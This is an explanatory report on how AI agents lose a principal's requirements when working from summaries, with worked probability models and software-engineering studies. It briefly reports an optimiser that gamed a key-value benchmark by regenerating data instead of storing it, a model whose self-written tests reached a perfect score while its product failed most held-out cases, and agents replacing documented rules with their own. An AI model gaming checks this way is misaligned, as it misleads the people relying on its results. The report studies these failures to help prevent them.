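# AI agents that act on a summary of what their principal wants

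## From what someone wants to what the agent is told

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, running code, searching for papers or sending messages. It chooses each step based on the results of the previous ones. Organisations now give agents work that used to go to a colleague. Often someone has already described the work at length in a requirements document, a bug report or a long exchange of messages, but the agent receives only a summary of a few sentences.

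People have always worked from incomplete instructions. *Mind the Intent Gap* (Tacheny, Mens and Mahmoudi, 2026) explains that a developer given a brief ticket (a written work request) knew the system, remembered earlier discussions and could walk over and ask. An agent has the text it receives and what it learned in training, and it fills the remaining gaps by guessing. Tacheny and colleagues base this diagnosis on experience at one software company and have not yet run their planned controlled trial.

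### Terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation whose wants the agent should serve. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its models to behave, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The person giving the instruction may not be the one who needs the result. For example, a junior developer may type an instruction for work that the finance department needs.

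The *source specification*, or source, is the fullest original statement of what the principal wants. It may be a requirements document, an issue, a policy, an earlier message, or a paper whose method the agent must reproduce. Some teams maintain it carefully. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice in which the specification is a version-controlled contract between people and agents, and the team derives code and tests from it. Elsewhere, the source is a chat thread that nobody has opened for months. A *summary* is any shorter restatement that the agent acts on in place of the source, whether or not its writer thought of it as a summary.

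A *requirement* is one condition that the finished work, or the way of doing it, must meet. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, treat each requirement as a yes-or-no test r on the finished state x, and define the outcome as the product of the tests:

U(x) = r₁(x) · r₂(x) · … · rₙ(x)

U is 1 when every requirement holds and 0 otherwise, so meeting seven of eight requirements scores 0. That is harsh if the failure is a missing log entry, but about right if a payment system sometimes pays twice. Liu and colleagues also report the fraction of requirements met.

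A *side constraint* is a requirement on how the agent does the task or on what it must leave alone, such as "ask me before deleting anything". Side constraints need their own name because the finished product often doesn't show whether the agent followed them.

### The chain and its losses

Between the principal and the result lie four steps:

want → source → summary → the agent's reading → the work

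*Elicitation loss* is whatever the principal wants that the source omits or misstates. Some of it is unavoidable. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that intent has no authoritative written form, since any statement of it is an approximation. They describe an AI optimiser asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names. It reached six times the throughput by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Nobody had specified that the store must keep the data users put in it. People also discover some wants late. In another of their examples, a company doesn't realise that refunds need human approval until an agent has processed its first four-figure one. Askell and colleagues describe "background desiderata", preferences that a user might not mention even when asked about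 goals, such as staying in the same programming language.

*Transmission loss* is what the source contains but the summary omits, weakens or changes. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example. In this benchmark, an agent interviews a simulated business user and then builds a second agent for that business. The planning agent, or orchestrator, had the correct name of the data field for incoming documents, "file_data", but told the sub-agent that wrote the code only that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The resulting program looked for fields called "content", "data" and "b64", so it never read the contracts it was built to review.

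In an *interpretation error*, the summary is adequate, or at least allows the right reading, but the agent misreads it. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of removing duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 3, 3, 5, one reading leaves 3 and 5, and another leaves only 5. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes a less obvious form, in which the agent considers a design that meets a requirement but then commits to one that does not. The second design seems acceptable because of conclusions the agent has drawn while working, which are not in the task description.

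In the last step, the agent turns its reading of the instructions into work, and it can understand them correctly but still build the thing badly. Srivastava and colleagues sort interface failures in almost the same way. They record an elicitation gap when the orchestrator never obtained a detail, a hand-off loss when it had the detail but left it out of every message to the sub-agent, and an implementation error when the sub-agent had the detail and still erred. The last category covers both misreading and bad construction. It also includes cases where a detail reached the sub-agent only after it had written the code, so their count of hand-off losses is a minimum.

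*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) defines task alignment as the distance between the specification the user intends and the one the agent infers. Because this measure combines every loss between the two, it can rank agents but can't show where a fault occurred. The location matters because going back to the source repairs a transmission loss but not an elicitation loss.

### Who writes the summary

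Users write many of the summaries, but they often don't know everything the agent needs. Tacheny and colleagues note that the answer to an agent's question may lie with a colleague from another discipline. Liu and colleagues study users whose understanding of their own task is incomplete or mistaken. In their leading example, checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that timed-out payments have usually gone through and only the reply was lost, so a plain retry charges customers twice. The user did not leave this out on purpose. Annotators who read real coding sessions for *BASIS* (2026) also found support for separating what users state from what the task requires.

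Other agents write summaries when they delegate. Under Anthropic's constitution, an orchestrating model acts as a user or operator for its sub-agents, so a sub-agent takes the summary as its principal's instruction. In the *AppSci-Bench* system, each call to the sub-agent also starts a new conversation, so the sub-agent has no earlier wording to consult.

More of the principal's intent is lost when a request passes through a long chain of agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by assuming that each handoff loses a share ε of the intent, so k handoffs lose 1 − (1 − ε)^k. At a loss of 3% each, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The model assumes that the rate of loss is constant, that the agent never returns to the source, and that every part of the intent is equally likely to be lost. In real restatements, some parts are more likely to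 be lost than others. A request can also be expanded before it is shortened. Tacheny and colleagues describe a three-line need that one agent turns into a forty-page document and another cuts to five bullet points, with nobody reading the forty pages. The bullet points may then accurately summarize sentences that the first agent made up.

Finally, an agent summarises for itself. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so many systems replace its working history with a summary when that history nears the limit. This is called *context compaction*. Agents also leave notes for another agent that will take over. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models, and all of them lost something at such a handoff.

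### An invented example: eight requirements for refunds

Suppose an online shop wants to add refunds to its payment system. Finance, customer support and engineering have agreed a document with eight requirements. A user who read it some time ago tells a coding agent, "Add refunds, full or partial, keep a log, and managers should probably sign off big ones." The shop's existing code stores every amount as whole pence and tags each charge with a unique key so that a repeated request does not charge the card again.

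| Written requirement | In the user's sentence | Where else the agent could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Never refund more than was paid | Survives by implication: "full" is the most a refund can be | Payment records and common sense |
| 2. Allow partial refunds | Survives | No need to look |
| 3. A repeated request pays only once | Gone | The code: charges already work this way |
| 4. A manager must approve refunds over £500 | Weakened: "must" becomes "should probably", and £500 becomes "big" | The source or a person |
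| 5. Do not change the ledger module | Gone | The source or a person |
| 6. After 90 days give store credit | Gone | The source or a person |
| 7. Log each refund with its reason | Weakened: the log stays, the reason goes | Perhaps the code, if other logs hold reasons |
| 8. Store amounts as whole pence | Gone | The code: existing amounts |

Even the limits that remain in the summary protect less than they seem to. "Full or partial" limits the size of a single refund, but three partial refunds of 40% each add up to more than the customer paid, and the agent has to notice that itself.

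An agent can recover requirements 3 and 8 from the code, because earlier developers met the same problems and solved them there, but it may not look. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) found that coding agents capture the intent and scope of a task most reliably and do worse on code structure and the meaning of data. OpenAI's Codex agent covered about 42% of the expected points in each of those last two areas, and the whole-pence rule concerns the meaning of data.

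Requirement 5 is harder because the ledger's code may not show that anyone wants it left alone, and since refunds end up as ledger entries, a tidy design may well begin by editing that code. The £500 limit and the 90 days are business decisions. Other figures would have been just as sensible, so the agent can't work out the right ones from the code. If the project's files happen to include a copy of the refund policy, an agent that opens it has found part of the source.

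### Kinds of error

The three losses locate a fault in the chain. A second set of terms describes what became of the requirement.

In the simplest case, *omission*, the user's sentence leaves out requirements 3, 5, 6 and 8. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents ask for clarification, creates omissions by rewriting clear tasks as if they came from a user who has a goal but doesn't state the boundary conditions.

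*Weakening* leaves the requirement visible but makes it less strict. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a reviewing agent reports that a document lacks the security approval it needs before it can be sent out. The handoff note calls the approval a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but asks to send the document anyway. The word "approval" appears at every stage, so a check for the topic alone would miss the problem.

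Sun and colleagues break a binding condition into four parts: that action must stop, what has to happen first, who can settle it, and what to do meanwhile. The summary "Managers should probably sign off big ones" keeps the manager but makes the condition vague and leaves out the instruction to stop. Requirement 4 itself omits what should happen to a £600 refund while it waits for a manager. This is an elicitation loss, so even the most careful summary would have the same gap.

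*Substitution* is replacing a requirement in the source with a different one. An agent does this when it decides that "big" means £1,000, or when it sends money back to the card after 90 days. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed runs and found that the most common main fault was an agent replacing a rule the project documented with its own.

An *unsupported addition* is a requirement that nobody has. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes up a rule to silently drop duplicate refund requests. In the invented shop, requirement 3 is close to that rule. The same code can be a good inference in one project and a fabrication in another, and you can't tell which from the code alone.

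The remaining kind is *reliance on the wrong or an outdated source*. The user may have been remembering a spring draft with a limit of £200. The result can then be wrong even if every later step is correct. Liu and colleagues' audit includes a related fault, in which agents based their work on the project owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it.

A requirement can change twice before it reaches the code. For example, a user who means £500 tells the agent "big", and the agent then uses £1,000. Anyone reading the finished code sees a definite figure and can't tell from it that the instruction was vague.

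### Passing every check and still being wrong

Engineers have long distinguished *verification*, which checks work against the specification, from *validation*, which checks it against what the principal needs. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering guidance, describes verification as checking whether "the product was done right" and validation as checking whether "the right product was done". It calls for validation in the intended environment, by the actual users where possible, and warns that systems sometimes complete verification and then fail validation.

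In an older definition, which UC Irvine lecture slides take from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, verification checks whether the products of one phase fulfil the requirements set in the previous phase. In the chain above, this checks each link only against the one before it. An agent that has only the user's sentence will test the refund feature against that sentence, and every test will pass: full and partial refunds work, a line appears in the log, and a £5,000 refund brings up a request for a manager. But the feature also pays twice when a customer clicks twice, and it has altered the ledger. Verification against the source would have caught both faults. Only validation would reveal that the feature has nowhere to hold the £600 refund.

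Krentsel and colleagues call the general case a *false acceptance*, which occurs when checks accept work that would violate the stakeholders' intent under some condition that matters. They add that more reviewers may not help if all of them work from the same incomplete documents. The problem is especially acute when the agent writes its own tests. In one *AppSci-Bench* run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was building a customer-service agent for a bank and wrongly assumed that the agent had no tools to look customers up by email or name. One of the five test scenarios it wrote rewarded asking for an account identifier instead. Over successive rounds, the score on these tests rose from 0.785 to a perfect 1.0, and the optimiser reported nothing left to fix. The finished agent succeeded in only 5 of the benchmark's 97 held-out scenarios. The two scores come from different samples and measures, and Srivastava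 and colleagues do not attribute every failure to the wrong assumption. But because the assumption was in both the tests and the code, more rounds of those tests could not have exposed it.

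## What can be inferred from a summary, in theory

### A summary adds nothing to its source

Information theory sets a limit on what an agent can learn from a summary. Let W stand for what the principal wants, S for the source and M for the summary. If the summariser works from the source alone, the *data-processing inequality* holds:

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; S)

A summary made only from the source cannot carry more information about the principal's wants than the source does. It carries as much only if it keeps everything in the source that bears on those wants. Information here means *mutual information* (I), a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

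Suppose the principal wants a program to run on a particular one of four servers, and the agent at first considers all four equally likely. A source that names the server carries two bits of information, enough to pick one option out of four. If the summary mentions only "one of the Frankfurt machines", and two of the four are in Frankfurt, it carries one bit. However carefully it reads the summary, an agent with no other information will then choose the wrong server half the time.

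The lowest error rate achievable from a source is never higher than the lowest achievable from a summary of it, because anyone who has the source can produce a summary in the same way, apply the best possible rule for deciding what to do from the summary, and make mistakes exactly as often. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves this for messages that agents pass to each other.

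The gap between the two sides of the inequality equals I(W; S | M), the information that the source would still give someone who had already read the summary. It can be large even when the summary is true. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example with two agents. One knows which of two equally likely connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. Each reports its estimate of the probability that the two match, which is 50% whatever it has seen. Both estimates are correct, but together they reveal nothing, whereas the names of the two connectors would have settled the question. In nine settings of a related synthetic task, Chu and Shen calculated how much a model should lose by working from such estimates instead of the underlying facts. For the larger of their two main models, the measured loss was within 0.020 nats of the calculated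 loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

### Where the limit stops applying

The inequality compares only the summary with the source. If an agent also reads the code, E, then M and E together can carry more information about W than the source alone. This is how the agent in the refund example could recover rules missing from the user's sentence. A conversation with the principal can also reveal wants that nobody wrote down. Even so, an agent with the code and the source can always do at least as well as one with the code and a summary of that source.

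A user may also add information that the source lacks to a summary, such as a limit that the team changed yesterday. Because the summary then draws on more than the source, the inequality no longer limits it to the information in the source.

The result also applies to an ideal reader, whereas language models use long texts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela point out that the inequality therefore doesn't guarantee that a long source the model reads badly will serve it better than a good summary. Anchan and Sen (2026) describe the trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A single agent makes more errors as its working text grows, while a fresh agent that starts from a summary makes errors because the summary lost information. Splitting a task between agents helps once the first effect is larger than the second. They measured both effects on a bookkeeping task with one model and calculated that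 splitting should do better beyond about ten steps. It did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they tested no other lengths, so the results don't show where the advantage begins. An agent may therefore have good reason to work from a summary while keeping the source available for particular questions.

### What silence means

Often the agent most needs to interpret something that isn't in the summary. Suppose that 30% of sources for a certain kind of task contain a rule of the form "do not touch X", and that a summariser who meets such a rule keeps it with probability r. The agent receives a summary with no such rule. Either the source had the rule and the summariser dropped it, which has probability 0.3(1 − r), or the source never had it, which has probability 0.7. The chance that the source contains the rule is therefore

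0.3(1 − r) / (0.3(1 − r) + 0.7)

A source with no rule about X isn't conclusive either, because of elicitation loss. The last column of the table assumes that every written rule reflects a real want, and that the principal still wants X left alone in 5% of the cases where the source has no rule.

| Chance r that the summariser keeps the rule | Chance that the source contains it, after a silent summary | Chance that the principal wants X left alone |
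|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Only the bottom row matches the risk an agent would infer if it read the source itself and found no rule. The risk is higher in every other row, so an agent has less justification for acting when a summary mentions no rule than when the source contains none. If the summariser is careless (r = 0.25), the absence of a rule from the summary barely lowers the agent's estimate from its initial 30%.

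The agent rarely knows r, but it can learn something about it from the rest of the summary. Suppose half of all summarisers are careful and keep each rule with probability 0.9, while the other half keep each rule with probability 0.25. When a summary from an unknown writer is silent on a possible rule, the chance that the rule exists but was left out is about 0.15. If the same summary includes another rule of this kind, the writer is probably careful, and the chance falls to about 0.09. This calculation assumes that careful writers are careful about everything, which is not always true. *Facts Without Rules* (2026), which examines private information in handoffs between agents, describes summarisers that keep a fact and drop the restriction attached to it. When that happens, many accurate facts in a summary are poor evidence that it also includes all the restrictions.

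### A stated goal as evidence

An agent can infer even less from a summary's silence about situations that the writer never considered. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) based a formal method on this observation in *Inverse Reward Design*. A *reward function* is a rule that scores a robot's behaviour, and the robot normally treats the score as the definition of its goal. In their method, the robot instead treats the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

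In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that must reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so her function contains nothing useful about lava. When the robot later encounters lava, it drives straight through if it takes the function literally.

The method rests on one main assumption: a designer is likely to choose a reward function to the extent that it produces good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she designed it for. Write g for the stated goal, g\* for the true one and T for that environment. Then

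P(g | g\*, T) ∝ exp(β · V)

where V is the average score, under the true goal, of the behaviour that g produces in T. The number β expresses how good the designer is at this job. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at high values she almost always picks one of the best available functions. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to work back from g to the probable values of g\*.

An Alice who hates lava and an Alice who doesn't mind it would have written the same function with the same probability, because T contains no lava and V is therefore the same for both. If the robot assigned the two equal probability beforehand, it still does. This is the top row of the table, where r = 0 and silence about lava doesn't change the probabilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then had the robot draw a sample of goals it still considered possible and choose a route that did well under the worst of them. In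 simulated grid worlds, it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the stated reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and worked from raw sensor readings, though the problem became much harder when the designer had defined the reward on the output of a terrain classifier.

The same reasoning suggests that a user who writes "tidy up the test folder" while thinking of temporary files has expressed no view about the one folder that holds customer data. But the method requires knowing T exactly, and an agent given only a sentence must guess what the user was picturing. The method also requires that the robot's range of possible goals include something close to the true one, and that its rewards be weighted sums of measured features.

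Another weakness is the model of the designer's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat errors as simple and unsystematic, but people forget things in systematic ways, and the method was tested on simulated designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several stated goals, which it assumes are independent given the true goal. This assumption is risky for summaries. If two colleagues restate the same faulty ticket, an agent that treats their accounts as independent evidence will become too confident.

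*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead models the stated goal as a random approximation of the true goal that, given the true goal, doesn't depend on the environment. Under this model, knowing the environment doesn't help explain why something was omitted, whereas in inverse reward design it is the main clue. The right model for a given summary depends on whether its writer had a particular case in mind.

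Planning for the worst case also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things, including a giant pot of gold, along with the lava. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be a better use of the robot's uncertainty.

### Many requirements and many handoffs

A summary can be likely to keep each requirement and still be likely to lose at least one. If a source has eight requirements and a summary keeps each independently with probability 0.9, it keeps 7.2 of them on average, but the chance that it keeps all eight is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. By the strict measure in the first section, where one missed requirement means failure, the summary is more likely than not to be inadequate. If two more agents each summarise the previous summary with the same probability of keeping each requirement, the chance that all eight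 survive falls to 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08.

If each handoff loses a given requirement with probability ε, the chance of losing it somewhere in k handoffs is 1 − (1 − ε)^k, the formula from the first section. These calculations assume that losses are independent, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

Requirements tend to be lost together, because a summariser who skips page two loses everything on it. With the same 0.9 for each requirement, the chance that all eight survive could be as high as 0.9, if they are always kept or dropped together, or as low as 0.2, if the summariser never drops more than one at a time. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) uses the cautious end of this range for planning, because the chance that something fails is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure, whether or not the failures are independent.

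Unequal risks also distort the result. Suppose half the requirements have a 1% risk of being lost at each handoff and the other half have a 19% risk, for an average of 10%. Using the average, the formula predicts that 59% survive five handoffs. In fact 65% survive, but about two thirds of the higher-risk half are lost. The average hides this loss, and the higher-risk requirements may be the ones that matter.

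Anchan and Sen assume in their model that steps are independent, but they note evidence that mistakes already in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. A chain of agents also alters content as well as losing it. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* draws on the theory of *iterated learning*, in which each learner sees only the previous learner's output. The theory predicts that content drifts towards what the learners already expected. A rule that most programmers would follow anyway can survive such a chain because each agent would have reinvented it, while an unusual rule with a good local reason tends to turn into the usual one.

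Evidence from real systems only partly supports the formula. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) used 1,012 annotated records of multi-agent runs to test whether coordination failures rise with the number of handoffs as independence predicts. Results from one of the five agent frameworks strongly supported the prediction, and results from a second supported it more weakly. In the other three, the number of handoffs varied too little for a useful test. If the formula holds, about one brief in sixteen goes off target. The paper also found that research agents that found four times as many sources carried only 2.3 times as many forward. If requirements behave like search results, a retention rate measured on a one-page document will be too high for a thirty-page one.

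Checks at each handoff reduce how much errors compound. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* shows that a check which catches a fraction v of the errors at a step cuts the risk there from ε to ε(1 − v). With ε = 0.1 and v = 0.5, the chance of five handoffs without an error rises from 59% to 77%. Each check has to compare the summary with the source, because comparing it with the previous summary can't catch anything lost earlier.

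### Summaries that replace the history

In context compaction, the agent summarises its own history before it knows what it will need. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game. A condenser reads the history and writes a message of at most B bits. A question arrives only after the message is written, and an interpreter must answer it from the message alone.

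The main theorem states that the smallest B that keeps errors below a chosen level equals the *one-way communication complexity* of the task. This is the least information that one person must send for another, who holds the question and cannot reply, to answer it. Computer scientists have calculated this quantity for many kinds of question, and by the theorem their results also apply to compaction.

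An agent that can't reply to a summary may need a much longer one, as looking up an entry in a table shows. If one side holds K yes-or-no entries and doesn't know which one the other needs, it must send a number of bits proportional to K. If the other side can ask first, the question takes about log₂ K bits and the answer takes one, for a total of 11 bits when K is 1,024. Chu and Shen compared the two approaches using language models under a limit of 64 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). Asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100, while a one-shot message gave 74. Asking first gave no advantage for tables of up to 64 entries when they packed the whole table into a compact code, so asking helps most when the full record doesn't fit.

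Tirmazi and colleagues also compare compacting by selection, which keeps or deletes whole items such as old messages, with compacting by writing new text. For one family of questions about a set of n possible items, writing new text needs n bits and selection needs n log₂ n, ten times as many when n is 1,024. This favours written summaries in principle, but the theorem is about message length and doesn't guarantee that a language model can find or read the best encoding. The lower bounds are firmer, since no model can answer reliably from a message that is too short.

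Tirmazi and colleagues tested a deployed system, Anthropic's compaction service running Claude Opus 4.8, on a list of 15,000 web addresses. They told it that it would later be asked only whether a given address was on the list. After compaction, the model answered wrongly 51% to 56% of the time, no better than guessing. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard compact data structure for testing whether an item is in a set, would err on about a third of the questions. The model erred on 2% when the whole list was still in its context. Its summaries described the general character of the list and stated that the model could not store the entries.

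A list of arbitrary addresses is an extreme case, and ordinary requirements take much less space. Suppose that 10 files out of 10,000 are off limits, and the agent must be able to tell whether it may edit any given file. Identifying the ten takes about 111 bits, or 14 bytes, and their names fill a few lines. So when a compacted history omits a handful of side constraints, lack of room is a poor explanation.

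The theorem covers a single compaction. Tirmazi and colleagues call this the most favourable case for the agent, because each later compaction works on what the earlier one left, and they leave the effect of repetition as an open problem. They say agents don't summarise the full history afresh for every question because one new summary of an 800,000-token history costs about $13 and takes 26 minutes. Most agents do keep the full record in storage, though, and looking up one rule there takes much less work than summarising everything again.

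### Act, read or ask

An agent that doubts its summary can think harder about it, but this reduces only the risk of a wrong decision that comes from using the summary's information badly. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) separates this from the risk that remains even when the information is used as well as possible. In a small experiment, an agent assigned service appointments from short reports and got five cases out of eight right. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer who could open the underlying records got all eight, after an average of 2.25 further reads. The first agent had already made the best use of its reports, so reviewing them again could not improve its decisions.

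The choice between acting, reading and asking then depends on a few quantities. Let p be the chance that the source contains a rule that the summary dropped, and u the chance that the principal wants such a rule when the source has none. Breaking the rule costs L, reading the source costs c and asking costs a. Assume for now that the person asked always answers correctly, and that obeying a known rule costs nothing extra. The expected costs are:

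- act now: (p + (1 − p)u) · L
- read the source, then act: c + (1 − p)u · L
- ask: a

Reading is better than acting when pL > c, because reading removes the transmission loss. Asking is better than reading when (1 − p)uL > a − c, because an answer can also repair an elicitation loss. Suppose reading takes 5 minutes, asking takes 15 minutes of someone's attention and u is 0.05, as before. The table gives the expected time spent or lost, in minutes, for the two summarisers from the silence calculation.

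| Summariser | Cost of breaking the rule | Act now | Read | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (r = 0.25) | 10 | 3 | 5 | 15 | Act |
| Careless (r = 0.25) | 100 | 28 | 9 | 15 | Read |
| Careless (r = 0.25) | 1,000 | 281 | 43 | 15 | Ask |
| Careful (r = 0.9) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 15 | Act |
| Careful (r = 0.9) | 100 | 9 | 10 | 15 | Act |
| Careful (r = 0.9) | 1,000 | 89 | 53 | 15 | Ask |

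In the middle case, whether the agent should ask depends on the quality of the summary. If a mistake would waste more than two working days, the agent should ask even if the summariser is careful, because a 9% risk is then too high.

People sometimes answer wrongly, which makes asking less attractive. *CAPTURE* (2026) assumes that each question carries a fixed penalty and that answers have a known error rate, and it cautions that its theorem isn't evidence about how accurate real answers are. Suppose the user wrongly approves the change in a fifth of the cases where the principal wants X left alone. In the careless, 1,000-minute row, asking then loses about 71 minutes on average, so reading the source, which loses 43, becomes the better choice.

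Comparisons of this kind go back to work on the *value of information*, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966). Recent designs build them into agents. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, weigh the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it requires of the user. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the value of a hidden fact by how much worse the agent's plan can turn out if the fact stays unknown. By that measure, a question about X has no value if the agent wasn't going to touch X.

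How much work an agent must do to find missing details depends partly on what the summary includes. Ao and colleagues analyse a report with room for ten yes-or-no facts. It can record which of ten resources are available, or it can give the location of a backup that might be in any of 1,024 places. If most requests are for a particular resource, the agent can answer more of them immediately with the first report. But when someone needs the backup, the agent may have to check 1,023 places, whereas with the second report it never needs more than one check. The agent can avoid the long search if it can open the complete record with a fixed amount of effort. A summary that links to its source can therefore be short without making the missing details hard to find.

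Sometimes the agent can avoid the choice. Ao and colleagues prove that an agent can stop reading and still guarantee a correct result exactly when one action is right under every version of the source that is still possible. Putting new code in a separate file instead of editing X may be such an action, if no other requirement rules it out. It obeys any rule against editing X, and if the extra work takes two minutes, it is quicker than opening the source to check.

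## What studies of software projects found about requirements passed on by others

The calculations in the previous section use an assumed probability that a summary drops a requirement. Studies of software projects seldom measure this probability, but they describe people in the same situation, since developers often learn what a customer wants from an analyst, a manager or a salesperson.

### Customers, intermediaries and stand-ins

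Keil and Carmel (1995), in *Customer-Developer Links in Software Development*, compared more and less successful projects. They visited 17 companies and asked a manager at each to choose one project that had gone relatively well and one that had gone relatively badly, by the manager's own standard. This gave them 31 projects. Of these, 28 were in pairs from the same company, which helps the comparison because such projects share much of their setting.

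For each project they counted the *links*, the ways customers and developers exchanged information. Their list of 15 included interviews, workshops, prototypes, surveys and telephone support lines. A link is direct if developers deal with customers themselves. It is indirect if the information passes through an intermediary, such as a salesperson, or comes from a surrogate, a non-customer whom the team treats as a customer.

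In 11 of the 14 pairs, the more successful project had more links. The more successful projects averaged 5.4 links and the less successful ones 3.2. Ten of the 14 less successful projects had one direct link or none, but Keil and Carmel don't give the same count for the more successful projects, so this figure alone can't show that direct contact made the difference. The managers' accounts of what had gone wrong are better evidence on that point.

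A hotel chain was building a system to run its annual conference, which an outside consultant had always organised. The developers took their requirements from the consultant because the employee who would use the system had little experience of the work, and the finished system did not satisfy her company. An airline designed a system for all its ticket and gate agents but consulted only the small minority who worked on international routes. At a manufacturer, management was secretly planning to close shipping facilities, so the developers could talk to supervisors but not to the workers who would use the software. Another team interviewed field staff who had left the field three to five years earlier.

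According to the managers, the problem in these cases was that the stand-ins didn't know the work well enough to say what the users needed, not that anyone garbled a message. More careful notes would therefore not have helped. Keil and Carmel give this problem, which this report calls elicitation loss, as one of two reasons to distrust indirect links. The other is that intermediaries filter and distort what they hear, deliberately or not, which this report calls transmission loss.

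Some indirect links worked well. Managers of packaged software rated support lines 4.3 out of 5 for improving the product, compared with 3.8 for interviews with customers and 2.8 for sales and marketing. Keil and Carmel suggest that improving an existing product may require less direct contact than designing a new one. They also found that several of these companies had invested heavily in their support staff, who knew the product and were in constant touch with the developers. An intermediary apparently does less harm if they understand the work and are easy to reach.

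The managers knew how each project had ended when they described it, so they may have blamed failures on the go-between. Keil and Carmel excluded poor projects from the ratings of links because they noticed that managers marked down any link they associated with such a project. A project may also have more links because it is well run.

### What an interview adds and drops

*How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation?* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022) compared a customer's first ideas with the requirements that analysts wrote after interviewing him. A research assistant played the customer, a summer camp administrator who wanted software to manage the camp. He prepared by studying about 50 *user stories* that represented the customer's first ideas. User stories are one-sentence requirements of the form "As a parent, I want this, so that I can do that". Graduate students played the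 analysts. Each interviewed him twice for 15 minutes, two weeks apart, analysing the results of the first interview before the second, and then wrote 50 to 60 user stories. The researchers classified the work of 30 students.

On average, 30% to 38% of an analyst's stories contained only what the customer already had in mind, 54% to 63% added something new to one of his topics, and 12% to 20% introduced a topic he had not considered. These ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the average, and individual analysts varied more widely.

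The percentages are shares of the stories the analysts wrote, not of the customer's ideas, so if a third of the stories match his ideas, that doesn't mean two thirds of his ideas disappeared. The same caution applies to the most striking result, that requirements about customers, such as registering campers and maintaining their profiles, fell from 64.2% to 26.3% of all stories, a relative drop of about 59%.

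| Topic | Share of the customer's stories | Average share of an analyst's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 64.2% | 26.3% |
| Communication | 15.1% | 32.0% |
| Personnel | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| Running a camp | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Facilities | 5.7% | 8.0% |

This fall could have several causes. The analysts had to write roughly as many stories as the customer had started with, so every story on a new subject left less room for the old ones. An analyst might also have combined three registration stories into one. And some ideas probably never came up, since 30 minutes of interviews leaves about 36 seconds for each of 50 stories. Ferrari and colleagues matched stories to broad topics instead of to the original stories, because one new story could correspond to several old ones or to parts of them. Their data therefore can't show how many of the customer's requirements were lost.

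Much of the new material looks like discovery. Sixteen of the 30 analysts raised the topic of security or privacy, which the customer's stories did not mention. For instance, some asked that the app not read employees' personal phone data. A camp administrator who never thought of this would probably agree to it. The customer could also answer freely when his prepared stories didn't cover a question, so the conversation produced requirements that neither side had brought to it. Ferrari and colleagues conclude that analysts and customers create requirements together.

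Some additions were not improvements. Sixteen analysts also made the campers users of the system, although the original idea did not allow this and many campers would be too young to have a phone. Nobody asked the customer to accept or reject the finished stories, so the experiment can't separate useful discoveries from unsupported additions. The target of 50 to 60 stories may also have encouraged padding. The numbers are limited further because the experiment used only one product and one fictional customer, who had learned someone else's ideas. The analysts were also students, although most of them worked as developers or analysts too.

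In a second phase, each student looked at five or more similar apps and wrote 20 more stories. Between 28% and 42% of these were about topics the student had not covered before, most often maps and directions. Existing products, like existing code in the refund example, can suggest requirements that nobody mentioned. However, a feature in other camps' apps is only weak evidence that this camp wants it.

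### After the requirements change hands

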